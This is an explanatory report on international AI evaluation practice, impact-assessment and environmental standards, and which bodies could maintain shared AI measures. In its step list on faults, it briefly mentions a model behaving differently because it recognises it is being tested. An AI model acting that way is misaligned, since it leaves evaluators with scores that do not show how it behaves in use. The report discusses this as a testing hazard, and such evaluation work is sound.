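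Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026, where they completed the Network's *Best Practice*. It is written for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. Its main design principles come from the draft NIST AI 800-2, to which it refers readers for detail on nearly every step. The Network mostly added advice for third-party evaluators, especially on how to bring out a model's full abilities.

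This arrangement saved time because members did not have to write everything from scratch. It also gives one member's draft a lot of influence. If NIST changes its text after the public comments, the Network will have to either update its guidance or refer readers to advice that no longer matches it.

### The main steps

The guidance covers automated tests, in which software marks the answers. It takes evaluators through the following steps:

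1. Decide what question the test should answer, and define the ability it should measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions.
2. Choose an existing test that measures this ability. It should be hard enough to separate good models from better ones, and its questions should preferably not have been in the models' training data.
3. Fix the procedure, including the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring rules.
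4. Adjust the prompts and settings to bring out the model's abilities, which evaluators call elicitation.
5. Write the code, and give each version of the test its own number.
6. Try a small sample before the full run, and keep complete logs.
7. Look for faults. For example, a model may have found the answers online, or behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a test.

Evaluators can most easily fool themselves during elicitation. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts. The best prompt will score about 69 percent by luck. The guidance therefore recommends exploring with two to five questions, using 70 to 80 percent of the questions to tune the prompts, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score.

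The July guidance includes one lesson from the joint tests, advising evaluators to check an AI judge against human marks on a representative sample. It leaves out another lesson by giving no advice on how to translate a test or adapt it to local law, although members agreed in February that tests should cover different languages and cultures.

### How two institutes can get different scores

Two institutes can follow all of these steps with the same model and the same questions and still publish different scores. In an invented example, Institute A lets the model reason only briefly and gives it one attempt at each of 100 questions. Institute B lets it reason longer and gives it three attempts at each, counting a question as solved if any attempt is right.

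| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low | High |
| Attempts per question | 1 | 3 |
| Questions the model always gets right | 40 | 60 |
| Questions it gets right half the time | 40 | 20 |
| Questions it never gets right | 20 | 20 |
| Expected score | 60% | 77.5% |

Institute A can expect 40 correct answers from the first group and 20 from the second. At Institute B, the model has a one in eight chance (0.5³) of failing all three attempts at a question from the second group, so on average it solves 17.5 of those 20 questions, plus the 60 it always gets right.

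With complete logs, the institutes can explain most of this gap without rerunning any tests. Institute B can calculate that its average score per attempt is 70 percent, so its scoring rule accounts for 7.5 points of the difference. In this example, the other 10 points come from reasoning effort, but real institutes would first have to rule out other causes. For instance, the company hosting the model may run a compressed version, or one institute may have switched off the safeguards that make the model refuse requests.

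Both scores are valid. Institute A's is closer to the experience of someone who asks once and wants a quick answer, while Institute B's is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying and can recognise success. Under the guidance, evaluators should use the same scoring whenever they compare models, but may vary prompts and settings to suit their purpose. They should record and justify these choices.

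This makes scores easier to explain but does not make them equal. To compare an indicator across countries or years, governments would also need to fix the number of attempts and the reasoning effort. But fixed settings may suit some models better than others, so the institutes could publish one score under standard settings and another under the best settings they found.

### Systems, disclosure and priorities

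Members have also published papers on the questions they left open in February. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) starts from the fact that people use products that combine a model with company documents, filters, tools and memory. A model might invent a historical fact, but a customer service system built on it might invent a refund policy or pay the wrong refund.

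Singapore recommends testing a product with the same access its users have, with its tools and filters in place, and on tasks that match its purpose. For example, a medical records system should be tested on summarizing real consultations instead of answering multiple-choice questions. Evaluators should treat some failures as unacceptable however well the system does overall. They can judge other failures by comparing the system with its previous version, similar products or people doing the same work.

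The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot of real-world testing that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Such tests are more realistic than model tests but harder to compare, because a hospital and an airline will choose different tasks and tolerate different errors. The Singapore institute acknowledges that no existing reporting standard solves this problem.

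*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Canada's industry department (ISED), argues that evaluators should publish as much as they safely can, including their purpose, methods, settings and conflicts of interest. They should also give a margin of error. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 percent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. If the models' true rates were 83 and 87 percent, an evaluator giving them separate sets of questions would need about 1,250 questions per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 95 percent confidence level.

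This means that following the Network's advice on elicitation with a short test makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator keeps only 25 of 100 questions for the final score and the model answers 21 of them correctly, the confidence interval runs from about 65 to 94 percent. According to the guidance, the number of questions matters more than the percentages.

ISED would withhold dangerous technical data, jailbreaking methods, and a large share of the test questions from the public. If the questions were public, developers could train their models on them, and high scores would no longer be evidence of ability. But outsiders can't repeat a test they haven't seen, so secrecy conflicts with the Network's principle that others should be able to reproduce results. The institutes could ease this conflict by sharing secret questions with one another. A second institute could then confirm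 a score without publishing the test.

The paper from France's INESIA addresses how to evaluate AI with limited time, money and expertise. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that INESIA advises evaluators to start with the decision their work will inform and the results that would change it. They should then use light tests to see whether a deeper study is worthwhile. For example, a ministry that would reject any chatbot that reveals personal data should test for leaks first, because a failure would make the other tests unnecessary.

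Governments also have to decide how much testing to require from developers. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes research on how tests can give useful information about risk without excessive burden. The Network's guidance does not specify which steps an evaluator with little money should keep.

### The dispute over the name

The UK government presented the change of name as a sharper focus on the science of measurement, which has to keep pace with AI. The joint tests support this argument, because an institute can't make a reliable claim about safety if its AI judge misses half of the unacceptable answers. Better measurement therefore helps with any later work on harm. A technical agenda may also be easier for ten members with different politics and legal powers to agree on.

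The opposing view is that governments have retreated from safety and social questions. The network has dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done. The official announcement emphasises trust, adoption, jobs and growth. NIST states that its centre's participation aims to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", aims that are political as well as scientific.

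The Network's choice of subject also partly supports this view. Its joint tests had examined whether models would help with crime, leak private information or commit fraud, whereas its first guidance deals mostly with capabilities and leaves out attempts to break safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. But automated capability tests are a sensible place to start, because they are cheap and new evaluators are likely to run them first. After the name change, the Network also published the results of its joint tests on languages and agents.

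The Network had done less work on social questions to begin with. The joint tests measured how models and agents behaved, not what happened to the people who used them. The change has probably made the Network less likely to take up societal effects soon, and it has said that its next guidance will prioritise the capabilities of agents. If it later published guidance on harmful behaviour or on studies with people, that would be good evidence against a retreat.

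### What societal effects would require

The July guidance excludes most of the methods closest to societal effects, including human uplift studies, tests of AI agents and "open-world" evaluations (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives evaluators no method for getting from a score to a claim about people's lives.

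A model can improve in tests while the harm from its use grows. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million medical questions a year, 5 percent of the answers are dangerous, and people act on a tenth of those. That makes 5,000 dangerous decisions a year. If a new model halves the error rate but people ask three times as many questions, the total rises to 7,500. The Network's methods could measure only the error rate. A government would need surveys or company records to count the questions, and studies of patients to learn how often they follow the advice. It would also have to know what those patients would have done without the chatbot.

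Parts of the guidance would still be useful for such work, because statistical offices also have to define what they measure, report uncertainty and keep old and new versions of a question apart. For example, if the Census Bureau had put a version number on its AI question, readers could have seen that they should not join the series from before and after November 2025.

The largest addition would be a shared method for studies with people. NIST's draft practices on uplift could be a starting point, as its earlier draft was for the July guidance, and NIST's ARIA pilot includes a way to record how conversations go wrong. The Network could then run a joint trial. If each of its ten members recruited 200 people for the same task, the trial would have 2,000 participants, 16 times as many as AISI had for each task in its productivity pilot. The margin of error would be about a quarter as large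 if results varied about as much within each country. Members could also see whether AI helps people in Kenya as much as people in France, which testing the model alone cannot show.

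## How formal standards for AI impacts are written

The Network produced its first guidance in about seven months because only ten members had to agree on the text. A formal standard on AI usually takes about three years because dozens of countries can comment and vote on it. In return, companies can cite it in contracts, governments can cite it in laws, and a committee has to keep it under review. Standards bodies have already published several documents on AI's impacts, but most describe how an organisation should assess its own systems. They don't produce figures that a government could add up, although environmental standards come closest.

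### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC write AI standards together, under rules that took effect on 5 October 2026, according to ISO (2026). Each country takes part through a national body, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). On each committee, some national bodies are participating members, which commit to working on drafts and voting, while others only observe. The table shows the main stages in the ISO/IEC (2026) directives.

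| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to move on | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or other authorised group proposes a standard | Support from two-thirds of participating members that vote, and experts from at least five of them (four on small committees) | 12-week vote, or 8 weeks if the chair shortens it |
| Working draft | Experts write the text | Agreement within the working group | No fixed time |
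| Committee draft | National bodies comment | Consensus, as judged by the chair | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Final approval | All national bodies vote on the final text, unless the enquiry led to no technical changes | The same as for the enquiry | 6 weeks |
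| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes the standard | Nothing further | Up to 6 weeks |
| Review | The committee confirms, revises or withdraws the standard | A committee decision | Within 5 years, then up to 12 years after each confirmation |

A draft can meet one of the enquiry's two thresholds and fail the other. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 20 for and 10 against, and six other national bodies vote in favour. Two-thirds of the participating members support the draft, but 10 of the 36 votes are negative (28 percent), so it fails. Negative votes count only if they come with technical reasons, so if two of the ten opponents gave none, 8 of 34 votes would be negative (24 percent) and the draft would pass.

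The committee stage requires consensus rather than a fixed share of votes. Consensus means general agreement, without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to be heard but no veto, and if it is unclear whether consensus exists, the chair can settle the question by a two-thirds vote.

With a single committee draft, the votes and consultations take 38 weeks (12 + 8 + 12 + 6). A project has 36 months to reach final approval, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, and ISO and IEC now automatically cancel projects that miss the deadline. Committees therefore spend most of the time writing drafts and answering comments, since they must respond to every one. Time spent testing a method in several laboratories doesn't count towards the deadline, which should help standards for measuring things like energy use.

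Committees can also publish documents that need fewer votes. A technical specification, which covers a subject that is still developing, needs a two-thirds majority of participating members in an eight-week vote. A technical report needs only a simple majority, but it can't contain requirements or recommendations.

### Who takes part

ISO and IEC set up their AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the committee's secretariat, and the committee's chair, Wael Diab, is also American. In December 2020 the committee had 31 participating and 16 observing members, according to an archived ISO page. National bodies nominate the experts who write the drafts, and many of these experts work for technology companies.

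Outside organisations can join as liaison members. ISO lists 25 that work with the whole committee, including the OECD, UNESCO, ITU, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. They can't vote, but they can propose new standards, and the committee must treat their comments the same way as those from national bodies. The list does not include the ILO or the UN Statistical Commission, even though a standard on AI and jobs would need to match their definitions.

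Most standards bodies use similar stages, as AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* explains, but they differ in who makes the decisions. ITU is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies and universities can pay to join its technical work. It can approve a routine technical text after a four-week final call if nobody raises a substantial objection, but governments decide on texts that affect regulation.

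IEEE, a professional association for engineers, does not vote by country. Individuals or companies join a working group to draft a standard, and a separate group votes on it. At least 75 percent of the voting group must return a ballot, and 75 percent of those who vote yes or no must approve. A company can take part directly in IEEE and ITU, but in ISO and IEC it has to persuade a national body.

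### What ISO/IEC 42005 asks an organisation to record

The main formal standard on societal effects is ISO/IEC 42005, which SC 42 published in May 2025. ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025) gives guidance to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. The process has roughly six steps:

1. Write down how the organisation will carry out assessments, and connect them with its existing reviews, such as those for privacy.
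2. Decide when to assess a system, what to cover and who is responsible.
3. Set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and scales for rating impacts.
4. Carry out the assessment and analyse the results.
5. Record and report the results, and have the right person approve them.
6. Monitor the system and update the assessment.

The standard also lists what the record should contain. The table applies its headings to an invented case, in which a hospital uses AI to decide which patients to scan first.

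| Heading | What the hospital might write |
|---|---|
| Purpose and uses | The system ranks patients by urgency. Staff must not use it to refuse a scan. |
| Data | It learned from ten years of records, with few patients under 18. |
| Algorithms and models | A supplier built the model, and the hospital adjusted it. |
| Where people use it | Two hospitals, in English only |
| Interested parties | Patients, radiologists, family doctors |
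| Benefits and harms | Urgent cases wait less, but patients with unusual symptoms may wait longer. |
| Failures and misuse | Staff may follow the ranking without reading the notes. |
| Measures | A doctor reviews every patient in the lowest group. |

An assessment like this could prevent harm. For example, a manager who has to write down that the data contain few children may decide to keep children out of the ranking. The organisation also has to consider benefits, which incident reports leave out.

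An impact assessment records a judgement about one system. Each organisation sets its own scales, so the ratings can't be added up. For example, one bank might call an impact "high" if it affects more than 1,000 people, and another if it affects more than 1 percent of customers. A faulty loan model that affects 5,000 of a bank's 2 million customers, or 0.25 percent, would have a high impact under the first rule but not the second. A national count of "high-impact" systems would depend heavily on which rule each bank used.

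The standard also covers only effects that have happened or an organisation could reasonably foresee. A marked-up final draft from ISO/IEC contains headings for both "potential" and "reasonably foreseeable" impacts, and the published version uses the narrower phrase, "reasonably foreseeable". This limit is fair to the organisation, which can't list every conceivable harm. But a government also wants to know about effects that nobody expected and effects that no single organisation causes, such as a fall in hiring across thousands of firms.

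Governments could make these assessments more useful by asking for a short annex with fixed definitions. Each organisation could report how many people its system made decisions about in the past year, how many appealed, and how many won. Governments could then add up the figures across organisations, although the appeal figures would still leave out people who didn't appeal.

### Well-being indicators in IEEE 7010

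IEEE 7010, a recommended practice from 2020, puts more weight on measurement. It covers 12 areas of well-being, including health, work, education, community, the environment and life satisfaction. An organisation identifies the people its system affects and consults them. It then chooses indicators, collects data, uses the results to improve the system, and repeats the process.

Many of the suggested indicators come from established surveys, which lets an organisation compare its users with the general population. Suppose the users of a companionship app rate their lives at 6.8 out of 10 before they start and 6.9 a year later. If the national average also rose by 0.1 points, the change probably had a cause other than the app. ISO/IEC 42005 doesn't supply a shared set of questions that would make this comparison possible.

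However, asking users and non-users the same questions doesn't make the two groups comparable. Lonely people may be more likely to download the app, and users it disappoints may leave before the second survey. Organisations also choose which indicators to use, so two companies may have few in common. IEEE 7010 could therefore supply questions for a national survey, but it doesn't provide a national measure by itself.

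### What the new report on benchmarks covers

In July 2026, SC 42 published ISO/IEC TR 42106, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, which examines whether organisations could test different AI systems to different standards. Under this approach, a simple model that chooses advertisements from estimates of people's income would need less demanding tests than a large neural network that uses the same estimates to decide on home loans. The document does not provide a measure of AI's effects, though its title could suggest one.

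The report reviews existing frameworks, identifies gaps in them and works through three cases: recommending training at work, recognising what a user wants, and planning a patient's treatment. A system's expected social impact helps determine how demanding its tests should be, but the tests measure the system's quality. A bank could use this approach to justify stricter testing of its loan model without learning how many customers lost their homes because of the model.

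### A shared plan for environmental standards

Environmental effects suit formal standards better than effects on fairness, because they have physical units such as the kilowatt-hour that are the same in every country, while the meaning of a "high" impact on fairness varies. It is still hard to decide which energy use to count.

In October 2024 the French environment ministry brought together experts from ISO, ITU and IEEE, in partnership with the OECD and UNESCO, to keep the three bodies from writing conflicting methods. The group published a plan for the AI summit in Paris, the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2025), and an update under the same title (2026) for the summit in India. Both are roadmaps and have no force as standards.

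Both versions name greenhouse gas emissions, energy, water and raw materials as the basic indicators. They also propose that a company report its AI systems' emissions per year for its corporate accounts, and per unit of work, such as a token or an image, so that users can compare systems.

The 2025 plan had four objectives: common indicators, methods for assessing impacts, ways to reduce them, and management systems. The 2026 version added three more, on indirect effects, new indicators (such as biodiversity and noise), and public understanding. Indirect effects include savings, as when a factory uses less power because of AI, and rebound effects, in which greater efficiency makes a service cheaper and people use more of it.

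The update also closed some gaps in the original. The original asked for the costs of handling data only as far as the assessor could determine them, and the update dropped that qualification. The update also asks companies to report both training and use, and to document their assumptions when they divide the impact of shared equipment between AI and other services.

The table shows the main documents in the 2026 plan. CEN and CENELEC are European standards bodies, and ETSI is their counterpart for telecommunications. The dates for drafts are tentative.

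| Document | Subject | Status in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | Environmental sustainability of AI systems | Published 2025 |
| CEN/CLC/TR 18145 | European report on sustainable AI | Published 2025 |
| ITU-T L.1801 and ETSI ES 204 135 | Guidelines for assessing AI's environmental impact | Published |
| ISO/IEC 21031 | Carbon emissions of software | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 30134, nine parts | Performance indicators for data centres | Published |
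| ITU-T L.1410 and L.1480 | Life-cycle impacts of digital products, and their effects on other sectors' emissions | Published |
| IEEE P7100 | Measuring AI's environmental impacts | Draft, due 2026 |
| CEN/CLC/prEN 18287 | European guidelines and metrics for AI systems and services | Draft, due 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 20125 | Environmentally sound design of digital services | Draft, due 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42112 | Efficient training of models | Draft, due 2026 |
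| ISO/IEC TS 42111 | Lightweight AI systems | Draft, due 2027 |
| ITU-T L.Score_AI | Scoring the impact of AI systems | Draft, due 2027 |
| ITU-T L.AggregatedAI | AI's total impact in the world, a country or a city | Draft, due 2027 |

The last draft matters most to governments because it is meant to produce a national figure. It will have to specify which country counts each impact. If someone in France uses a chatbot that runs in Ireland, France could count the electricity because its resident used the chatbot, or Ireland could count it because its power stations supplied it. Either rule works if every country follows it, but if France uses the first and Ireland the second, both will count the same electricity.

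### How boundaries change the energy used by a prompt

Google's figures for its Gemini chatbot show how much the choice of boundary matters. In August 2025 the company reported that a median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. That figure included the AI chips, the computers that support them, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and the data centre's cooling and power supply. Google's estimate was 0.10 watt-hours when it counted only the active chips.

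The two estimates differ in more than which equipment they count. Google attributed 58 percent of the larger estimate, or 0.14 watt-hours, to the active chips, which is more than the entire smaller estimate. A standard therefore has to specify how to measure each component as well as which components to include.

Google left out the energy for training, the internet connection and the user's own device. Including training would require estimating how many prompts a model will answer before the company replaces it. The table uses an invented figure of 50 gigawatt-hours for training.

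| What the figure covers | Watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|
| Active chips only (Google's estimate) | 0.10 |
| Chips, supporting computers, idle machines, cooling and power supply (Google's estimate) | 0.24 |
| The same, plus training spread over 500 billion prompts | 0.34 |
| The same, plus training spread over 50 billion prompts | 1.24 |

A median is also the wrong figure for estimating a national total. If 90 of every 100 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours and the other 10 use 5 watt-hours, the median is 0.24 watt-hours but the average is 0.72 watt-hours. A government that multiplied the median by the number of prompts would count only about a third of the electricity used. Long tasks by AI agents could make this error much larger.

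The choice of carbon accounting matters too. ISO/IEC 21031 calculates a score for software as follows:

carbon per unit of work = (energy × carbon intensity of electricity + emissions from making the hardware) ÷ units of work

Google reported 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per prompt, after accounting for the clean electricity it buys. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, 0.24 watt-hours would produce about 0.10 grams before counting hardware. Both methods are useful, because Google's credits the company for paying for clean power, while the grid figure is closer to what the local power stations emit.

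Figures from different companies are even harder to compare. In July 2025 the French developer Mistral reported 1.14 grams of emissions and 45 millilitres of water for a response of about a page. Google's figures were 0.03 grams and 0.26 millilitres. Some of the gap may reflect efficiency or the length of the answers, but Mistral also used a broader life-cycle method, while Google counted only the water its data centres consumed. Customers can't tell from these numbers which chatbot does less damage, and a common rule for what to count would be far more useful to them than more precise figures.

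### Whether the process is too slow

SC 42's record supports the complaint that formal standards take too long. The committee agreed to start the vote on ISO/IEC 42005 in April 2022 and approved the project for TR 42106 in April 2023, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). ISO/IEC 42005 then took 37 months to reach publication, and TR 42106 took 39, although it was a technical report with no requirements. In 2024 the committee set an October 2026 deadline for an amendment to its terminology standard, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024).

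The environmental plan shows similar delays. Its 2025 version listed 16 standards documents for completion that year. By February 2026, eight had appeared, if ITU-T L.1801 is counted as the successor to an earlier draft on greenhouse gases. The other eight, including IEEE P7100, had been postponed to 2026. One draft, on lightweight AI, moved up from 2028 to 2027.

Delays in writing standards can also hold up laws. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act by April 2025, a deadline the two bodies missed. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures, including letting some drafts skip the final vote after a successful enquiry. The next month the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because the standards weren't ready.

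This is strong evidence that a government shouldn't set a legal deadline on the assumption that standards will be ready in time, but weaker evidence about how long a simple measure would take to standardise. The European standards have to turn broad legal duties into technical requirements, and companies that follow them gain a legal presumption that they comply, which gives companies reason to dispute every word. A definition of energy per prompt would probably cause fewer disputes, though companies with inefficient data centres would still have reasons to prefer one that counts less of the energy they use.

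Defenders of the process reply that agreeing slowly is better than quickly producing several incompatible methods. They have a point, since a measure that changes every year can't produce a time series. Committees can also use technical specifications when a subject is still changing, and the new rules let ISO and IEC adopt suitable documents from other organisations. ISO and IEC can also appoint a maintenance agency to update a document that needs frequent changes.

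The new 36-month limit will stop projects from drifting for years, but it may help less than it seems to because it cancels late work. Committees might therefore choose easy subjects, even though governments most need a shared method for the hardest ones, such as indirect environmental effects.

### Who can afford to take part

Critics also argue that large companies have too much influence over standards. Taking part is expensive because experts spend years reading drafts and attending meetings, and their employers usually pay. A company that sells AI can treat this as a business cost, but a small charity can't. The company's experts may know things nobody else does, such as how a data centre shares power between services, so excluding them would produce worse standards. But they also have a reason to choose definitions that suit their employers.

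Richer countries hold most of the leading positions. In November 2024, people from high-income countries held 15 of the 17 posts that ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed for SC 42 and its working groups. People from China and South Africa held the other two. The French-led plan has a similar imbalance. Of the 43 contributors to its two versions, at least 18 worked in France and only four worked in the Philippines, Vietnam or Kenya, including one at a UN agency.

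ISO and IEC give each country one vote, however rich it is. Their rules also forbid hosts to charge participants a fee and say that in-person meetings should offer remote access. But a country has more influence by helping to write the first draft than by voting at the end. A country that wants water use reported by region, because its rivers are running low, needs someone in the drafting group when it chooses the indicators.

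Civil society groups with liaison status can comment but not vote, and to work with a whole committee they must have members worldwide or across a broad region. National bodies could include local groups in their delegations and pay their expenses. This would help groups without an international organisation more than another invitation to comment.

Paywalls make outside scrutiny even harder. ISO/IEC 42005 costs 181 Swiss francs for 39 pages. A large company can easily afford that, but a researcher comparing ten standards at that price would pay 1,810 francs, and people affected by an AI system can't easily check whether its owner followed the standard. ISO and its national members rely partly on sales to fund their work.

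Free access is possible, since ITU publishes most of its technical recommendations without charge and IEEE offers IEEE 7010 for free. SC 42 has supported making its terminology standard free too. The case for free access is strongest for definitions that governments want to use in surveys or laws, because everyone who has to answer a question needs to know what it means.

### NIST's attempt to start with a better draft

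NIST launched a pilot in 2025 to speed up the writing of AI standards and involve more people in it. NIST collects ideas from the public and writes a "zero draft", a fairly complete text that it can submit to a standards body as a proposal. The pilot's first subjects were documenting datasets and models, and testing and evaluating AI systems.

A zero draft can save time on the working draft, but it can't shorten the 38 weeks of votes and consultations. If experts would otherwise take 15 months to produce a first text and NIST gives them one that needs only five months of changes, the standard could arrive ten months sooner. The saving would disappear if national bodies disagreed with NIST's approach and rewrote the text.

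The pilot could also widen participation, because people can comment without joining a national delegation or paying for a draft. However, whoever writes the first text strongly influences the result, as NIST did with the Network's guidance. Other countries may be reluctant to start from an American document, especially on a subject where their laws differ.

So far NIST has applied the method to documentation and testing, which concern AI systems more than their effects on society. Energy use would be a good next subject, because the 2026 environmental plan already lists the indicators and the main disagreements. NIST could publish a draft definition of what counts toward energy per prompt, ask several companies to apply it to the same tasks, and give the results to ISO, ITU and IEEE together. The results would show where the definition was unclear before any country had to vote on it.

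## Which bodies could maintain shared measures

A measure needs a maintaining body to last 20 years, even if NIST or anyone else writes a good first draft. This body revises the measure, settles disputes about its meaning and keeps the series running. No organisation does this yet for AI's societal effects as a whole, though several could take on part of the work. In September 2026, a group of national leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution for the most advanced AI.

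### What maintenance involves

Definitions go out of date as products change. For example, every office word processor might gain an AI assistant that runs by default. If owning the software counts as using AI, nearly every firm will count as a user and the indicator will no longer show differences between countries. If only deliberate use counts, managers will have to know whether their staff use the assistant deliberately. The body that maintains the measure must choose a definition, publish it and apply it everywhere. Governments will object to rulings that make them look worse, so the body also needs a fair way to hear objections and reach a final decision.

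Each revision threatens to break the series, as the Census Bureau's change of question did. The conversion factor that can repair it comes from an overlap, when statisticians ask both questions:

restated old figure = old figure × (result of new question ÷ result of old question, during the overlap)

In a hypothetical period when both questions are asked, 5 percent of manufacturers report using AI under the old question and 12 percent under the new one, a factor of 2.4. For professional firms the figures are 22 and 33 percent, a factor of 1.5. Multiplying an earlier figure of 2 percent for manufacturers by their own factor gives 4.8 percent. If the two sectors are the same size, a single factor for both would be 1.67, which would give only 3.3 percent and exaggerate how fast manufacturers took up AI afterwards. The method also assumes that the factor was the same in earlier years, which becomes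 less likely the further back it is applied.

Checking data is mostly routine. If a country reports that AI use rose from 20 to 60 percent in a year, someone has to ask its statistical office whether the survey question changed. A team of eight to do this work would cost $1.2 million a year, at $150,000 per person. Governments could easily afford that, but they would have to fund it every year, including the years when AI is out of the news.

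### The candidates compared

| Body | Mandate | Members | Funding | Speed of revision | Access to company data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Policy advice and comparisons between countries | Mostly high-income countries | Member contributions and voluntary grants | 15 months for the Hiroshima framework | Voluntary reports |
| ISO and IEC | Formal standards | National standards bodies | Membership fees and sales | About three years | Company experts write drafts but supply no regular data |
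| ITU | Technical standards and digital statistics | Nearly all governments; companies can pay to join technical work | Government contributions and company fees | Weeks to approve a routine text once it exists | Mostly through governments |
| UN Statistical Commission | Statistical standards | National chief statisticians | UN budget; countries pay for their own surveys | Yearly sessions; seven years for disaster statistics | Through national offices, which can often compel firms to answer |
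| UN Panel | Assessment of existing research | 40 experts | UN support and donors | Yearly report, with briefs in between | None of its own |
| The Network | Methods for testing AI | Nine countries and the EU | Each member pays for its own institute | Seven months for its first guidance | Members' own agreements and legal powers |
| New institution | Undecided | Undecided | None yet | Years to set up | A legal right, if its members grant one |

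The fastest bodies have few members, and those that nearly every country belongs to have little direct contact with AI companies. Only the OECD, the ITU and the national statistical offices that work through the Statistical Commission regularly collect figures from many countries.

### The OECD and its Index

The OECD already does more of this work than any other body. Besides the model surveys, the incidents monitor and the Hiroshima framework, it has published indicators that compare AI with human abilities, a method for estimating AI investment, and a Digital Well-being Hub. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) describes the Hub as a source of statistics on work, health, social connections and other parts of life, some from its own survey. The Hub comes closest to measuring societal effects, but it covers digital technology in general,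 so a government could not easily use it to tell what AI had contributed.

According to the OECD, the OECD.AI Index brings together comparable indicators of research, investment, innovation, talent, adoption and policy. An interactive version is due towards the end of 2026. Research, investment and talent are mostly inputs, adoption measures use, and the policy indicators track what governments do. None of the six areas covers changes in wages, health or the environment, so two countries could have identical results even if AI had raised wages in one and lowered them in the other.

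The emphasis on policy suits the OECD's role as an adviser. Its AI Principles recommend that governments invest in research, create a supportive policy environment and prepare workers for change. The Index covers many of the same areas, so it can help show whether a government is following that advice. To find out whether the advice works, the OECD would have to measure later changes in people's lives separately and compare them with the Index.

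Anyone who turns the six areas into a ranking also has to choose weights, and that choice can change the order. Suppose Country A scores 80 for policy and 40 for adoption, while Country B scores 50 and 66. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 58. If adoption counts for 60 percent of the total, B leads by about 60 to 56.

### What the Council of Europe committee asked for

Karamanli, a French member of parliament, wrote her report for a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Assembly debates the OECD's work every two years with members of parliament from other OECD countries. In a draft resolution of 8 September 2026, the committee welcomes the OECD's tools but finds that AI's precise impact on employment is still difficult to assess. It cites OECD estimates that the occupations at highest risk of automation account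 for 27 percent of jobs in OECD countries, although employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. These findings are compatible because AI may help with many of a job's tasks without replacing the worker.

The committee wants the OECD to add three things:

- indicators of a "regional AI divide", covering investment, skills, digital infrastructure, small firms' capacity to adopt AI, and new jobs;
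- a common framework for AI at work, which the OECD could develop with the ILO, unions, employers and others, and which would measure effects on autonomy, workload, health, skills and discrimination;
- a scorecard comparing countries on wages, hours and health, on access to training, on how many organisations involved workers when they introduced AI, and on how many systems had an impact assessment.

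The scorecard would fill the main gap in the Index by including effects, but it would mix them with risk practices, even though a firm can consult its workers and still cut their pay. Calculating the share of systems with an impact assessment also requires a count of all systems, and firms would count differently. One firm might count a chatbot used by ten departments as one system, while another counts it as ten.

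The proposed framework's distinction between "supportive" and "alienating" uses of AI would be hard to apply. For example, warehouse software that plans shorter routes may reduce how far workers walk but also set a faster pace. A better approach would be to measure workload and autonomy separately and let readers judge the combination.

The committee also wants the training figures broken down by gender, age, qualifications, employment status, region and company size. With two genders, three age groups, three levels of qualification, two kinds of employment, ten regions and three sizes of company, there are 1,080 combinations. A survey with 50 people in each would need 54,000 respondents per country. The OECD could publish each breakdown separately with a much smaller sample, but it could not say much about groups such as older women in small rural firms.

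The report is more a request from legislators than an independent evaluation of the OECD. Karamanli agreed the topic with the OECD and met its staff several times, and most of her evidence on AI comes from its publications. Her praise for the OECD's tools therefore adds little to the case for choosing it. Her list of missing measures is more informative because she had looked closely at what the OECD already offers.

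The main objection to the OECD is its membership. India and Brazil take part in some of its AI work through the Global Partnership on AI, but China does not, and most low-income countries have no vote on its decisions. Voluntary funding can also influence what it studies. Germany supported the OECD's main programme on AI and work, which has produced useful evidence since 2020. But a measure that depends on one donor can end when that donor's priorities change. Finally, the OECD would be judging the results of policies it recommends.

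### The standards bodies and the statisticians

ISO and IEC have the most orderly process for keeping a standard up to date, with scheduled reviews and a right for national bodies to appeal decisions. A company that bases its accounts on a formal definition of energy per prompt knows who can change that definition and how. But ISO and IEC don't collect national figures, so if they published a method for calculating AI's electricity use, their committees wouldn't be responsible for getting each country's total.

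The ITU does both kinds of work, so it is a natural choice for indicators of AI use in countries that the OECD doesn't cover. It has less expertise in labour markets or mental health, and some of its member governments would prefer not to publish unflattering figures.

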